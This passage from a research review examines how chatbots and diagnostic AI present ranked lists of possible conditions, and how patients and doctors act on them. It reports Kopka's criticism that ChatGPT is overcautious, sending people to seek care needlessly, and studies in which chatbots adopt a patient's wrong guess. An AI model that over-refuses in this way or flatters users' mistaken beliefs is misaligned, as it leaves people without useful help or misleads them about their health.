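People also did not always choose well from the lists. In the emotion task, the varying list contained the right answer 92% of the time, but participants picked it only 59% of the time. They would have done better to accept the model's first choice, which was right 67% of the time, but they could not tell which one it was because the lists did not show the model's order or probabilities. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about how long a list should be, but it did not test the effect of ranking.

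### The same list can support opposite decisions

Hullman and colleagues object that the best way to use a prediction set is undefined. A patient who knows that haemorrhage has a probability of 32%, and how bad each mistake would be, can use decision theory to choose what to do. The patient can't do this calculation from a list of two conditions without probabilities.

They describe several ways people might use such a list. The table applies four of them to the list "migraine, haemorrhage", for a reader who first thought migraine was 80% likely and haemorrhage 5% likely.

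| What the reader does | Probability they give haemorrhage | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Treats both entries as equally likely | 50% | Goes for a scan |
| Keeps their own estimates and rescales them so the list adds up to 90% | 5% | May stay at home |
| Prepares for the worst entry | Not needed | Goes for a scan |
| Checks whether their own guess is on the list | Not needed | Stays at home |

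None of these readers arrives at 32%. Real people also use different strategies. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which some participants chose a label for an image and then checked whether it was on the list, while others considered only the listed labels. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues described using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to decide which patients should stay in hospital.

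Prediction sets best suit a cautious reader who wants to avoid the worst outcome. This caution is often sensible for headaches, but a patient who applied it to every symptom would go to hospital very often.

Hullman and colleagues also criticise accuracy as a measure of good decisions. A doctor who investigates a possible melanoma that turns out to be psoriasis has named the wrong disease but may have made the right choice. By the same reasoning, the higher accuracy that Cresswell and colleagues found does not show that varying lists would help patients make better decisions.

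A reader of a ranked list learns that migraine is more likely than haemorrhage, but not how much more likely. The order is the same whether the probabilities are 57% and 32% or 98% and 1%. Adding percentages would help if they were reliable, but chatbots' percentages often are not.

A list still has one advantage over even a well-calibrated probability, because it could prompt patients to mention relevant facts they had left out. For example, a patient who sees haemorrhage on the list might mention that a parent died of a burst artery in the brain.

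### How lists change doctors' diagnoses

Doctors are better placed than patients to judge the entries on a list. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listened to a consultation and displayed a changing differential, with short reasons and suggested questions. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 difficult cases. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to have the assistant or not. With or without it, doctors could not look anything up, and they submitted up to three diagnoses at the end.

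| Adjusted result | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Difference in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the three | 62.3% | 74.6% | 12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) |
| Correct diagnosis first | 47.8% | 57.0% | 9.2 (−1.0 to 20.1) |
| Agreed with the assistant when it was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% | 17.0 (−2.7 to 36.8) |

The assistant significantly improved doctors' lists, but its effect on their first choice could be due to chance. The increase in agreement with wrong suggestions could also be due to chance, although the confidence interval includes very large effects.

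The last row has a baseline because the assistant also ran, unseen, when doctors worked alone. They still reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant 39% of the time. Difficult cases can mislead people and models in the same way, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion has not necessarily been influenced by it.

The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to make doctors slightly worse on the easiest ones. But the researchers defined a case as easy if unaided doctors had solved it, and some of those successes were probably luck, which would make the assistant look harmful by comparison. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (11%) longer. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

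*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), an older experiment, shows where on a doctor's list the AI's influence appears. Twenty-two doctors in Japan read 16 written cases, with two minutes for each. Half of the doctors also saw ten suggestions from an AI system. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list lacked the correct diagnosis in half of them.

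| Place on the doctor's own list | Matched the AI's list, without seeing it | Matched the AI's list, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69.9% | 80.1% |
| Second | 49.4% | 67.1% |
| Third | 43.1% | 61.7% |
| All places | 55.1% | 70.2% |

Seeing the AI's list changed doctors' second and third diagnoses more than their first. This is consistent with the stronger effect on three-diagnosis accuracy in Madrid, and with McDuff and colleagues' finding that AMIE helped doctors more with the rest of the list than with the top. These changes could be useful, since a doctor who adds a condition in third place may test for it. But when the AI's list did not contain the correct diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses doctors wrote after seeing it still came from that list.

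Experienced doctors matched the AI's list less often than interns did. They said they usually made their own list first, while most interns looked at the AI's list soon after reading the case. These groups were very small, and Harada and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance.

### When every suggestion is wrong

Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, studied what doctors did when an AI tool made no correct suggestion. Eleven doctors in Thailand, from general practitioners to specialist radiologists, examined 150 ultrasound images of the liver and bile ducts. They examined every image twice, with and without the tool, at least four weeks apart. The tool displayed a main suggestion, its confidence, its three most likely answers and the part of the image it relied on.

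Doctors' odds of making a correct diagnosis were 3.3 times as high with the tool as without it. However, when all three suggestions were wrong, their odds of giving the same answer as the tool were 3.8 times as high as without it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.8).

If doctors would have made the same mistake 10% of the time anyway, 3.8 times the odds would raise that to about 30%, which is about three times as often, not 3.8. The interval is wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. More experienced doctors were not clearly more resistant, but each group of radiologists had only two members.

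The three suggestions were only one part of the screen, so the list may not have caused the effect. For example, doctors were more likely to follow the tool when it displayed high confidence. They also had no information about the patient's symptoms or age, which might have helped them reject a wrong answer. But the study shows that offering several options is not enough to make even doctors sceptical.

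The benefits of a list are also hard to separate from those of a good first suggestion. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 orthopaedic doctors to diagnose 40 rare diseases, then showed them an LLM's main diagnosis together with five alternatives for each disease. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones.

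The LLM's main diagnosis was right in 90% of the cases, so doctors could have done even better by copying it and ignoring the alternatives. Because no group saw the main diagnosis alone, the study cannot show whether the alternatives helped. The doctors also saw the same cases twice in one day, so some of the improvement may have come from the second try.

### Agreement in 102,059 virtual visits

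The largest study of doctors and ranked lists used data from ordinary care. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care*, Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues (2023) analysed 102,059 visits to an online practice that used technology from the US company K Health. An AI system asked each patient about 25 questions and listed up to five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. A clinician then read the list and a summary of the answers, spoke to the patient by text or video, and recorded a diagnosis.

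In *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026), the AI's list included the clinician's diagnosis in 84.2% of visits and ranked it first in 60.9%. The title describes this as accuracy, but the researchers call it concordance, meaning agreement between the AI and the clinician. A visit would count as a success even if both mistook a haemorrhage for a migraine. The clinicians had also seen the list before they decided, and the study had no comparison group of clinicians who had not.

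Zeltzer and colleagues tried to check for this influence. They gave three other clinicians the AI interviews from 220 of the visits, without the AI's list or the original diagnosis. On average, these clinicians chose a diagnosis on the list 85.7% of the time, almost the same as the 84.1% for the clinicians who had seen the list. All three agreed on a diagnosis in 128 cases, and that diagnosis was always on the AI's list.

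This makes it less likely that clinicians were simply copying the AI. But the reviewers worked only from the AI's interview, so if the AI had not asked when a headache began, they would not have known either. The study did not follow patients to find out what they had. K Health funded it, and most of its authors had worked for the company or received fees from it.

The figures also leave out many uncertain cases. The researchers excluded 5,790 visits where the clinician recorded more than one diagnosis, because agreement was hard to define. They excluded another 9,946 where the clinician recorded only a symptom, a vague condition or an administrative task. Agreement was highest for problems that are usually easy to recognise, such as bladder infections (98.9%), and much lower for asthma (32.9%) and unspecified abdominal pain (20.8%).

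Patients also saw a list of possible conditions before deciding whether to see a clinician. About 491,000 people completed the AI interview, and fewer than 118,000 went on to a visit. The rest may have felt reassured, gone to another doctor or decided not to pay. They are probably one of the largest groups of laypeople ever to receive such a list, but the study followed only those who had a visit.

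### Explaining why one diagnosis fits better than another

A list might be easier to use if the chatbot explained its order. Woodcock (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, tested a simple version of this with 750 healthy people in the UK. Each watched a three-minute video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that few people have heard of. The diagnosis came with one of four randomly assigned explanations:

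- the symptoms that pointed to it
- the number of people with the same symptoms who had received that diagnosis
- a comparison with another condition, such as that the chatbot would have suggested migraine if the patient's scalp and jaw had not hurt
- no explanation

The comparison is the closest of the explanations to how a doctor separates the conditions on a differential, but none of them significantly changed people's trust. For migraine, the differences between the four groups were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.65). For temporal arteritis they were closer to significance (p = 0.09), and Woodcock suggests that explanations matter more when people know little about a disease. That is plausible, but separate tests of people's faith in the chatbot and their understanding of its answer also found no significant effect for temporal arteritis.

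The viewers were not ill, saw only one diagnosis and did not have to decide what to do. An explanation could also be useful without raising trust. If a patient's scalp does not hurt, the comparison gives them a reason to doubt the diagnosis, so their trust should fall. The experiment could not detect this benefit because it did not measure whether people could tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

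### One answer, a hedged answer or a ranked list

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned laypeople to receive a single diagnosis, a hedged one or a ranked list from a chatbot. Three studies come close. Kim and colleagues compared plain and hedged AI answers but did not include lists. Cresswell and colleagues compared two kinds of list but did not include hedged answers. Bhise and colleagues compared all three approaches, but they used an imagined doctor instead of a chatbot and included only 71 parents.

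Their results suggest that a list reduces trust less than "I'm not sure" alone, but they do not show that it reduces trust less than a hedged diagnosis such as "I'm not sure, but it may be a migraine". Hedges may have little effect if people overlook them. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), participants generally rated a medical chatbot as confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. A second diagnosis is probably harder to overlook than a "may", although no study has tested this.

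Whether a list makes people more accurate depends on how well they choose from it. Compared with accepting the first diagnosis every time:

*change in accuracy = (share of cases with the correct diagnosis lower on the list × how often readers pick it) − (share with it first × how often readers abandon it)*

The K Health figures illustrate this if we assume the clinicians were right. The correct diagnosis was first in 60.9% of visits and lower on the list in 23.3%. Readers who picked it out half the time when it was lower would gain 11.7 percentage points. They would lose that gain if they also rejected a correct first diagnosis 19% of the time. Patients could easily do both, since they usually lack the knowledge to tell the conditions apart. In the emotion task, people with lists did worse overall than the model's first choice, even though they could read the comments.

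A patient does not have to pick the right diagnosis to benefit from a list. Someone who reads that their headache is probably a migraine but could be a brain bleed has a reason to go for a scan. A general statement of uncertainty gives them a much weaker reason because it does not mention the bleed. This is the best argument for lists, but it applies only when the dangerous condition is on the list and the patient reads far enough to see it.

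A list can also do harm if it leaves out the right diagnosis. The doctors in Japan and Thailand leaned towards wrong suggestions despite their training, and patients are unlikely to be more resistant. Longer lists omit the right diagnosis less often but add more conditions to worry about. A trial should therefore include cases in which the list is wrong, and measure whether people seek the right care as well as whether they name the right disease.

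## What members of the public keep from the conversation

A user can settle on the wrong condition even when a chatbot has named the right one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) traced where the right condition was lost by comparing what a model could name by itself, what it mentioned in conversation, what the user wrote down afterwards and what the user decided to do.

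### A trial with 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients at home, including cases of subarachnoid haemorrhage, gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best disposition for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, each wrote a differential for every scenario, and the researchers pooled these into a list of relevant conditions.

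The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

Participants chose a disposition and named all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list. Wrong conditions carried no penalty, so participants lost nothing by listing a whole differential.

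### Where the relevant condition disappears

The table shows how often at least one relevant condition was present at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, and in about 69% when they had only what a participant told them. The loss was larger between the conversation and the participants' final answers. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition named one themselves.

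The chatbots usually suggested more than one condition. They averaged 2.21 per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the list. Someone who picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling which suggestions to keep.

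The participants reduced a short differential to roughly one diagnosis, although the question asked for all the relevant conditions. They would have scored much better by copying down everything the chatbot suggested, since about 69% of them would then have listed a relevant condition. The doctors who used AMIE made a similar mistake, but they had the training to judge its suggestions.

Some participants may have left out the relevant diagnosis unintentionally. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* reports that participants did not always notice or remember it when they wrote their final answer. Others may have read it and rejected it. A clearer layout would help people who overlooked the condition but not people who thought it implausible.

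The scoring slightly exaggerates the fall from 94.9% if the models wrote longer lists than participants did, because a single match counted as correct. Poor spelling is unlikely to have mattered much. The software allowed for small differences in wording, and it wrongly rejected only two of the 200 answers the researchers marked by hand.

### What people told the chatbot, and what it asked

To find out why the models did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

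Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" This invites the chatbot to discuss stress when the participant needs to know what else could explain the symptoms. One participant withheld information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. That is a sensible check, but withholding information makes a good answer less likely.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, they focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the most alarming example, two participants described the symptoms of the haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the chatbots advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

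Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each problem was, but a larger study supports the idea that better questions would help. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four gathered more information before giving a final list of diagnoses.

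The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, judged against diagnoses users reported receiving from a health professional. Accuracy was similar whether the chatbot asked the standard questions doctors learn or chose its own. The right diagnosis was among the first five in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own, a difference that could be due to chance.

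These figures describe the chatbot's list, not what users took from it. A good interview could reverse much of the fall from 95% to 69% in the trial by Bean and colleagues, but would not by itself help users choose between the listed conditions.

### Better at naming conditions, no better at deciding

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the three chatbot groups combined (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 34.5% of chatbot users named one, about 48% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely, by a factor of 1.57, to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

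Yet the control group did not choose better dispositions. Across all four groups, 43.0% of participants chose the disposition the doctors had agreed on, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. On their own, the models chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, so they were much better at naming conditions than at recommending what to do about them.

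The control group named more of the relevant and dangerous conditions but made no better decisions, which complicates the argument that a patient who knows the dangerous possibility will seek the right care. Some of them may have known the name of a condition without knowing how quickly it needs treatment. If a chatbot lists "subarachnoid haemorrhage" without saying that it requires a hospital visit that day, the patient has to work out the urgency, which is more important than the name.

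The trial's design limits how far its results apply. Participants received £2.25 for their time and read about someone else's symptoms, so they didn't have the pain or fear that might make a patient read more or less carefully. They could also reread the scenario, whereas a patient has to work out which sensations are worth mentioning.

The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models from that year. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models are likely to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

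The trial did not vary the format of the chatbot's answers, which is its most important limit for communicating a differential. Participants kept little from ordinary replies containing about two conditions, but the trial did not test whether they would have kept more from a ranked list, a prediction set or a reply that put the must-not-miss condition in its own sentence.

Bean and colleagues found that simulated users, though cheaper to study, were a poor substitute for real people. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results for each scenario did not predict those of real people. This is a reason for caution about every test with simulated patients, including the biased patients that Zuo and colleagues used and the patients with graded beliefs in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026).

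### An app that improved decisions

People can make better decisions after consulting software. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom-assessment app. Such apps typically take the user through a series of questions, then list possible conditions with advice on where to seek care.

In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Half then saw the app's results for that case and half saw ChatGPT's reply, and everyone chose again.

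| Correct decisions | Before the app | After the app | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor's appointment | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

The app raised overall accuracy by 11 percentage points, while ChatGPT did not raise it. Most of the app's benefit came from people who had planned to see a doctor about something they could treat at home. ChatGPT halved the share of correct decisions about problems treatable at home. Both tools may have helped with emergencies, but neither improvement was statistically significant, and only about 22 people per group had an emergency, judging by the percentages.

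The researchers entered the whole description into ChatGPT themselves and showed participants the reply, so omitted symptoms and leading questions cannot explain ChatGPT's result. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed ChatGPT's main advantage over a fixed questionnaire, which is that people can ask it about anything they do not understand.

The app's format may have contributed. Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two tools, and some valued the app's estimates of how many people out of 10 or 100 with the same symptoms had each condition. They missed such figures in ChatGPT's replies. But the two tools differed in almost everything, including the advice itself, so the trial cannot show that the numbers caused the difference in results. The interviews also suggest a risk that people will dismiss less likely conditions. One person saw an ankle fracture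 listed fifth, at 4 in 100, and decided to go with the most likely condition. A patient who reasoned that way about a 4% chance of a brain haemorrhage would stay at home, even though that chance is above the 3% threshold for testing in the earlier example.

Ada is also among the better apps and solved 19 of the 27 cases by itself. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, found that apps' average accuracy in choosing a level of care ranged from 26% to 88% across studies. LLMs ranged from 58% to 70% and laypeople from 47% to 62%. A person who picks an app at random could easily get worse advice than their own first guess.

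### Worry and needless visits

Patients were reading frightening lists of possible conditions long before chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* cites research showing that web searches can highlight severe or unlikely conditions and intensify health anxiety. Researchers use the term "cyberchondria" for health anxiety that online searching makes worse.

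The German interviews show how a list of possible conditions can lead to an unnecessary appointment. Some participants found the list so overwhelming that they gave up trying to weigh the conditions and decided to see a doctor quickly. One had been fairly sure that their symptoms were not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. They still thought the serious conditions were unlikely, but no longer trusted their original judgement.

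In the trial, 13% of the people who saw ChatGPT's reply changed to a more urgent option and 4% to a less urgent one. With the app, 11% changed to a more urgent option and 16% to a less urgent one. These shifts are consistent with what the interviewees described, but the researchers measured decisions, not worry. ChatGPT may also have told people directly to see a doctor, which would push them toward more urgent options just as a list of serious conditions would.

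Marvin Kopka has since criticised ChatGPT as too cautious. In HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, he argues that a system that mostly recommends seeking medical advice has little effect on people's decisions and may even lead them to use services unnecessarily. He sees more promise in building LLMs into quality-assured applications such as symptom checkers.

Bean and colleagues found, by contrast, that participants more often underestimated the urgency of a case, and that those who used an LLM did not rate it as significantly more urgent than the control group did. The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The German descriptions came from people deciding whether to seek care, and few described emergencies, so the most common possible mistake was choosing too much care. The British scenarios included a haemorrhage and a pulmonary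 embolism, and participants had five levels of care to choose from, which left more room to choose too little.

A chatbot that left dangerous conditions off the list to spare users worry would fail the few who have one. It would be safer to include them and say which symptoms make them more likely, so that users without those symptoms have a reason to feel reassured.

There is some evidence that software can reduce patients' uncertainty without sending everyone to hospital. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients' intentions and the care they actually sought after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. The patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. Like the German trial, this study supports tools designed for assessing symptoms but provides little evidence about general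 chatbots.

### When the AI agrees with the user's own guess

Many people consult a chatbot with a diagnosis already in mind. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an AI agrees or disagrees with their diagnosis. Eighty-one people read eight short cases. For each, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recorded AI recommendation and then answered again. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that half agreed with the participant's choice, whatever it was, and half did not.

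| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Estimated time to decide | 2.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The AI gave its recommendation in either a warm, human-sounding voice with audible breaths or a flat, mechanical one. Participants noticed the difference and rated the human-sounding voice as more trustworthy, but the voice had no significant effect on their decisions, confidence or speed. The content of the recommendation mattered far more. For confidence and speed, the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect of voice unlikely.

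Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias. They accept that participants could have changed their diagnoses simply because they deferred to the AI, since someone who always followed it would change only when it disagreed. They therefore rely mainly on participants' confidence, which rose by almost a point when the AI agreed with them and barely fell when it disagreed.

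That average combines two groups. Participants who switched were 0.24 points more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, while those who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident. The people most shaken by the disagreement probably switched, so those who kept their answer were probably the more stubborn or more certain ones. We would expect their confidence to fall only a little even if nobody was biased. The experiment is good evidence that an AI's agreement makes people more confident, but weaker evidence that they discount its objections.

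Participants reconsidered after agreement in only 4 of 324 cases, although the agreement contained no information about whether they were right. Whichever explanation is right, a chatbot that adopts a patient's wrong guess, as many models did in the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, could make the patient more confident and less likely to look further.

A list might not prevent this, since some readers only check whether their own guess is on it. The researchers suggest that chatbots should prompt users to consider alternatives and ask themselves why their first guess might be wrong, but did not test either idea. Their participants always heard a single recommendation about an invented case. Most participants were under 35, and most came from the researchers' own networks, though 16 were recruited at an event.

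### Trials that could fill the gaps

A much larger trial in China may show more clearly what people do with several possible diagnoses. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial enrolled 6,360 adults. Each read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible causes in order of likelihood, and chose how soon to seek care. They then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and revised both answers.

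Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the registry record, lists the study's completion date as July 2025. The main outcomes are whether a participant's three diagnoses include the correct one and whether the participant chooses the right level of care. Top-1 accuracy is a secondary outcome. Comparing it with top-3 accuracy could show whether a chatbot helps people add the right condition to their list, put it first, or both. No results appear to have been published.

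The rules for excluding participants will matter for interpreting the results when they come out. The researchers excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but search engine users only if they finished in under three. They also excluded answers such as "don't know". The first rule could remove people who quickly accepted a chatbot's answer or lost patience with it, and the second removes those who remained most uncertain, though both kinds of user are common outside a trial.

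No completed trial appears to have tested how members of the public use the answers of a model released in 2026. A trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, which began recruiting in July 2026, still uses GPT-4o, but it addresses the question of format that Bean and colleagues left open. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes the design. The control group gets ordinary GPT-4o. The other group gets GPT-4o with instructions to ask clarifying questions and then list possible conditions, the approximate likelihood of each and a recommended level of care with brief reasons.

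The researchers plan to enrol 220 people and finish in July 2027. If the new interface does better, they will not know whether the questions or the list caused the improvement, because both change together. A third group that received the questions followed by an ordinary reply would let them measure the two effects separately.

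## What a useful chatbot answer contains

The new interface in the Lahore trial does much the same as a doctor who explains a differential well. The evidence so far supports an answer with five parts:

- one or two questions that separate the leading conditions
- a short ranked list
- the must-not-miss condition, with some indication of how likely it is
- the finding that would change the order
- one clear disposition, with safety-netting

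No published trial appears to have tested all five together, and the evidence for some parts is much better than for others.

### What each part is for

A question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change what the patient should do. In the invented headache example from the start, 50 of 1,000 patients have a haemorrhage. If a chatbot asks whether the pain peaked within a minute, 140 will say yes, including 45 with a haemorrhage, and 860 will say no, including 5 with one. The probability of a haemorrhage is then 32% for those who say yes and 0.6% for those who say no. Since the test threshold is 3%, only the 140 who say yes would need investigating. Without the question, all 1,000 would, because each has a 5% probability of a haemorrhage.

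Once a patient has said yes, more questions would only cause delay, because the patient is unlikely to type an answer that lowers the probability of haemorrhage from 32% to below 3%. That answer would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.065, meaning that people without a haemorrhage gave it about 15 times as often as people with one.

The list should probably contain two or three conditions. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people remembered little even from replies that named about two, and some of the German participants who saw longer lists gave up weighing the conditions. But nobody has tested lists of different lengths with patients.

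Stating how likely a must-not-miss condition is can be hard, because general chatbots' percentages are unreliable and their "possibly" can cover a wide range of probabilities. A chatbot can instead tie the likelihood to an action, as in "less likely than a migraine, but likely enough that you need a scan today". The reader doesn't have to guess whether that means 10% or 30%, since the advice is the same. The model still has to judge correctly whether the condition is likely enough to justify the action.

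If the answer includes the finding that would change the order of the likely conditions, patients can correct a list based on an incomplete description. This part of the answer has the least evidence behind it. The closest test is Woodcock's comparison of migraine with temporal arteritis. The comparison did not affect trust, and the study did not measure whether people spotted wrong diagnoses.

The case for a clear disposition, meaning where and how urgently to seek care, is much stronger. Bean and colleagues' control group named more of the relevant conditions than chatbot users did but chose no better care, so an answer should say what to do as well as list conditions. Safety-netting, or advice on when to seek further help, is for patients like the five who answered no but had a haemorrhage.

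### Three replies to the same headache

Suppose someone who sometimes gets migraines tells a chatbot that a terrible headache started an hour ago and asks what it is. They do not mention how quickly it came on. The following replies are invented for illustration.

A single-diagnosis reply:

> This is a migraine. Take your usual painkiller and lie down in a dark, quiet room. It should pass within a day or two.

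A vaguely hedged reply:

> I'm not sure what is causing your headache. It could be a migraine, but headaches have many possible causes, some of them serious. You may want to speak to a healthcare professional if you are concerned.

A ranked reply:

> Did the pain reach full strength within about a minute? If it did, go to an emergency department now, before you reply. It may still be a migraine, but pain that sudden can also come from bleeding around the brain, and you need a scan to find out. If the pain built up more slowly, a migraine is the most likely cause. Bleeding around the brain and meningitis (an infection of the brain's lining) are much less likely. Rest and take your usual painkiller. Go to hospital at once if you develop a fever, a stiff neck, drowsiness, confusion or weakness, or if the pain suddenly gets much worse, because these can be signs of a bleed or meningitis. See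 a doctor if the headache has not eased in two days.

The ranked reply attaches an instruction to each answer instead of waiting for one, so it still works if the patient never writes back.

The table shows what would happen to the 1,000 patients if they all followed the single-diagnosis reply or the ranked reply. For the hedged reply, which leaves the decision to the reader, it shows what would happen if one in three went to hospital, whatever the cause. The last row is for a reply that sends everyone to hospital.

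| Reply | Patients who go to hospital | Haemorrhages among them | Haemorrhages left at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vague hedge | 333 | 17 | 33 |
| Ranked | 140 | 45 | 5 |
| "Go to hospital" for everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

The hedged reply leads to more than twice as many visits as the ranked one and catches far fewer haemorrhages, because it does not tell readers which headaches are dangerous. In practice, it would probably catch somewhat more than estimated, since sudden pain frightens people. The ranked reply would catch fewer than estimated, because some patients would ignore it. If only half of the patients it sent to hospital went, about 22 patients with haemorrhages would get there.

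In real data from the Norwegian records, about 44% of patients without a haemorrhage had a thunderclap headache. At that rate, the ranked reply would lead to scans for more than 400 of them. Walton and colleagues pooled studies that covered headaches peaking within an hour, so a real tool would probably also need a cut-off longer than a minute.

### What developers instruct models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version advises models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a wrong answer could cause serious harm (OpenAI, 2025). For the headache patient, that means mentioning the haemorrhage.

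The same version ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A differential does not fit this scale well. If the patient has a haemorrhage, the ranked reply puts the wrong diagnosis first but still sends them to hospital. Judged by its first diagnosis, the reply is a hedged wrong answer and ranks below no answer, even though it leads the patient to do the right thing.

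By default, models should use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and give percentages only if a user or developer asks for them. When facts are missing, they should usually attempt an answer while asking for those facts, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. Both rules are guidelines, the easiest instructions to override, so the developer of a headache tool could require percentages or have the model ask questions before answering.

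OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). That value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Models should still ask for clarification when they need it and warn users about overlooked consequences without overriding their decisions.

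The update also removes most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. That could make ranked answers less common, because people in earlier studies slightly preferred plain statements and treated them as confident. The honesty rules should limit this effect, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) also reports significant gaps between what developers promise in such documents and what their models do.

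Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Checking whether a model follows a rule such as "name the must-not-miss condition" is easier than checking whether it has good character, though a model that can apply the reason for the rule might handle unforeseen cases better.

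In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI counts it as progress when a model identifies missing facts, expresses uncertainty instead of sounding too sure, and makes clear when someone needs medical care. The company says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

### How HealthBench measures the answers

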